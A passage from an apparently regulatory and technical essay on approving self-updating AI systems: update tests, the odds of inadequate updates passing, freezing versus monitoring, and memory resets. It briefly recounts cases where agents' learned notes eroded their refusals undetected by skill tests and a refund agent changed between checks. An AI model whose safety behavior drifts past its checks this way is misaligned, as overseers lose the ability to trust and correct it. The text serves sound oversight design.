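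The more promising option is to specify limits on the result of learning. The provider lists the quantities that may change, sets an acceptable range for each, and commits to a test that every update must pass before it takes effect. This doesn't require anyone to understand the learning rule, and the checks on updates described earlier could enforce some of the limits.

A learning system can make many attempts at such tests, which raises the chance that an inadequate update passes by luck. Suppose a device must detect at least 95 percent of tumors in 200 fresh cases before an update takes effect. An update whose true detection rate is only 94 percent will pass about a third of the time. If the learned rule produces five such updates, the chance that at least one passes is almost 90 percent. With 5,000 cases per test, the chance for a single update falls below 1 percent. A plan should therefore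 fix the number of attempts and the size of the test as well as the threshold.

A test also limits only what it measures. The coding agent's notes would have passed any test of programming skill, even though its refusals fell by almost half. People who understand a rule can work out which side effects are likely and test for those, but if the rule is opaque, they have to test broadly and will still miss some. So a provider using an opaque rule can predetermine the system's measured performance, but it can't truthfully claim to have predetermined the changes themselves. Article 43(4) refers to both the system and its performance, which suggests that limits on performance alone may not be enough. Regulators have not yet settled this for learned update rules.

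### Freezing or monitoring

The cautious policy is to freeze a system after testing and require a new approval for every change. Users then get the system that the assessors examined, engineers can reproduce its failures, and outsiders have a definite point at which they can refuse approval. The refund agent's sudden change between two checks supports this policy, because even with regular testing, customers would have dealt with an untested version until the next check. If an agent serves 1,000 customers a day and its developers retest it every night, a bad lesson learned in the morning can affect nearly all of them.

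Freezing has drawbacks too. A frozen system can't correct its mistakes or adjust when its surroundings change, so it can become less safe even though it stays the same. Developers can also easily freeze the wrong part of a system. SE-Agent's weights were frozen, but this didn't preserve its refusals. To freeze an RL² agent completely, developers would have to stop its memory from changing, and it could no longer do the job they trained it for.

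Supporters of monitored adaptation can point to OpenAI, whose own tests missed failures that appeared in long runs. A longer approval process with the same tests would have missed them too. The company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so developers should begin with limited use, watch closely and be ready to pause or roll back. But monitoring detects a problem only after it has begun, so it is a poor safeguard for a device that could injure a patient before anyone reads the alert, though a reasonable one for a coding assistant whose work people can undo.

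Many systems can keep learning and still have each update tested before it is used. Developers can let a copy of the agent learn, test it, and release it as the next fixed version. They can also hold back new notes until the agent passes its safety tests with the notes in place. If it fails, they can remove the notes one at a time to find the cause, though this may not work if a combination of notes causes the problem. Both methods delay the use of what the agent learns.

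An agent that must adapt within minutes, such as a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, can't wait for a new version. Its developers can still clear its memory at the end of each session and limit how long a session lasts, so that every session starts from a tested state and stays within a tested length. In the two-armed bandit, cutting sessions from 20 steps to 10 reduces the number of full-length histories from 1.1 trillion to about one million. At a thousand tests per second, a tester could try them all in less than 20 minutes without knowing what the memory contains.
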